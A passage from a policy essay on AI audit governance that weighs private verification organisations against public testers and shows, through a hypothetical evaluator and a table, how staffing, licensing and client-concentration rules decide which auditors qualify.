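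The objection is therefore a good argument against requiring a fixed number of employees, but not against every minimum. A rule could require enough computing power to run the software and enough people to check it and explain the conclusion. The number of people could then fall as the tools improved.

### Should private auditors do this work at all?

Scholl thinks a market of private AI auditors would fail however competent the auditors were. He compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid an agency to rate their bundles of loans. If an agency employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency therefore lost business immediately. The agencies had government recognition, but any penalty for a bad rating would come years later and wouldn't threaten their survival.

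A minimum size would not have helped, since the main agencies were already large. Scholl expects IVOs to do whatever the government's rules require as quickly and cheaply as possible. Assigning IVOs to developers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but he argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs develop better tests.

Supporters of IVOs want to divide the work between government and the market. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, wants elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable and technical experts to determine whether a developer meets that standard. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a similar system in 2023, in which private regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving outcomes the government sets. In both proposals, an organisation that failed could lose its licence.

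The threat of losing a licence would deter bad work only if somebody discovered it in time. Nobody discovered the rating agencies' bad work until the loans failed. Regular inspections and planted faults could expose bad work sooner. They could also address part of Scholl's objection to random assignment, because an official could give more work to the IVOs that found more faults. IVOs would then have a reason to improve their tests even though developers couldn't choose among them.

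Stein and colleagues would give the most sensitive work to public bodies. They compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, and found that government was more involved where an accident could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive and checking it was expensive. For example, public officials take part at every stage of aviation safety, whereas private auditors test the security of radio devices and the government's role is mainly oversight.

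The paper concludes that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle governance, security and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Governments were also more involved in industries that, like frontier AI, had only a few large companies. If the number of audits grew, public bodies would need private help.

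The study describes how governments divide the work now, but it doesn't measure whether public auditors find more faults. The 737 MAX shows that heavy public involvement can fail. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility for frontier AI. They prefer private auditors overseen by a body that can pay more than a government department. Moving the work into government also wouldn't create more specialists, because public testers would have to recruit from the same small pool.

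English local audit offers some support for a mix of public and private auditors. In the government's consultation, 62% of respondents wanted some public provision and 9% opposed it. Supporters said it worked well elsewhere in the UK and avoided England's delays. These were opinions from people with a stake in the outcome, mostly from councils that badly needed auditors. Opponents feared that a public service would compete with private firms for staff and drive some firms away. The most common suggestion was for the public service to start with 20% to 25% of the market.

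Public auditors need checking too. *Providers of audit services* (2026), a new part of the local audit law, requires the Local Audit Office to have independent people inspect any council audits it carries out. The same rule would make sense for a government AI tester, which might face pressure to approve a national champion or to punish a company that ministers disliked. Scholl's complaint that good evidence hasn't kept vaccines out of politics applies to public testers as much as to private ones.

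If a public body did the most dangerous biology tests, private auditors wouldn't all need virologists, and the minimum for them could be lower.

### How the design decides who gets in

A hypothetical evaluator has 45 employees, 32 of whom run tests. It has no biologists on staff, but 20 outside specialists, including some biologists, each work for it two months a year. It audits three frontier developers. Each developer pays it $5 million a year and has four major releases. A regulator could reasonably choose any of the rules below.

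| Rule | Does the evaluator qualify? |
|---|---|
| At least 50 employees, starting now | No, it is five short |
| The same minimum, starting in two years | Yes for now, but it must hire five people |
| At least 50 people, counting every subcontractor | Yes, it has 65 |
| At least 50 full-time equivalents, counting subcontractors' hours | No, it has about 48 |
| At least 47 person-months of its own technical staff for each major release | Yes, but for only two of its three clients |
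| One licence, with every skill in-house | No, it has no biologists |
| Licences by level of assurance and type of test | Yes, for simpler audits and the tests its staff know |
| No more than 15% of income from one client | No, unless it earns another $18.3 million elsewhere |

The evaluator does the same work in every row, but whether it may keep auditing depends on small details of the rule. The two ways of counting subcontractors lead to opposite results because 20 people working two months each equal little more than three full-time staff. A regulator that counts people would encourage auditors to collect long lists of experts who are rarely available. Counting hours avoids this and still lets a small auditor bring in a virologist it couldn't keep busy all year.

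Excluding the evaluator would also reduce testing capacity. Its 32 testers can supply 384 person-months a year if they do nothing else, about a third of what all 24 major releases need at the low estimate. An immediate minimum of 50 employees would remove all of that capacity because the evaluator was five people short, even though it could meet the minimum by hiring accountants or lawyers who do no testing. With two years' notice, it could hire five more people, but the delay would also let auditors with serious weaknesses keep operating.

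A staffing minimum for each engagement better addresses the main problem, that the evaluator has too many clients for its staff. Its three clients need 564 person-months of work at the low estimate, so it would have to drop one or add the equivalent of 15 testers. A firm that wanted only one client could be much smaller. But 47 person-months is a rough estimate for a thorough test, and would be excessive for a minor update.

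Separate licences for different levels of risk would let the evaluator lead simpler audits and work under another lead auditor on the hardest ones. Brundage and colleagues propose specialty endorsements for fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so the evaluator could qualify in one before it had staff for the other. But more categories would mean more decisions for the regulator, and developers might choose a less demanding audit because more auditors could do it. The regulator would have to decide which level each model needs before the developer looks for an auditor.

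An engagement minimum is also harder to enforce than a minimum headcount. The regulator would need a staffing plan before each audit and time records afterwards, and would have to compare plans across clients, because the evaluator could promise the same 32 people to all three developers in the same month.
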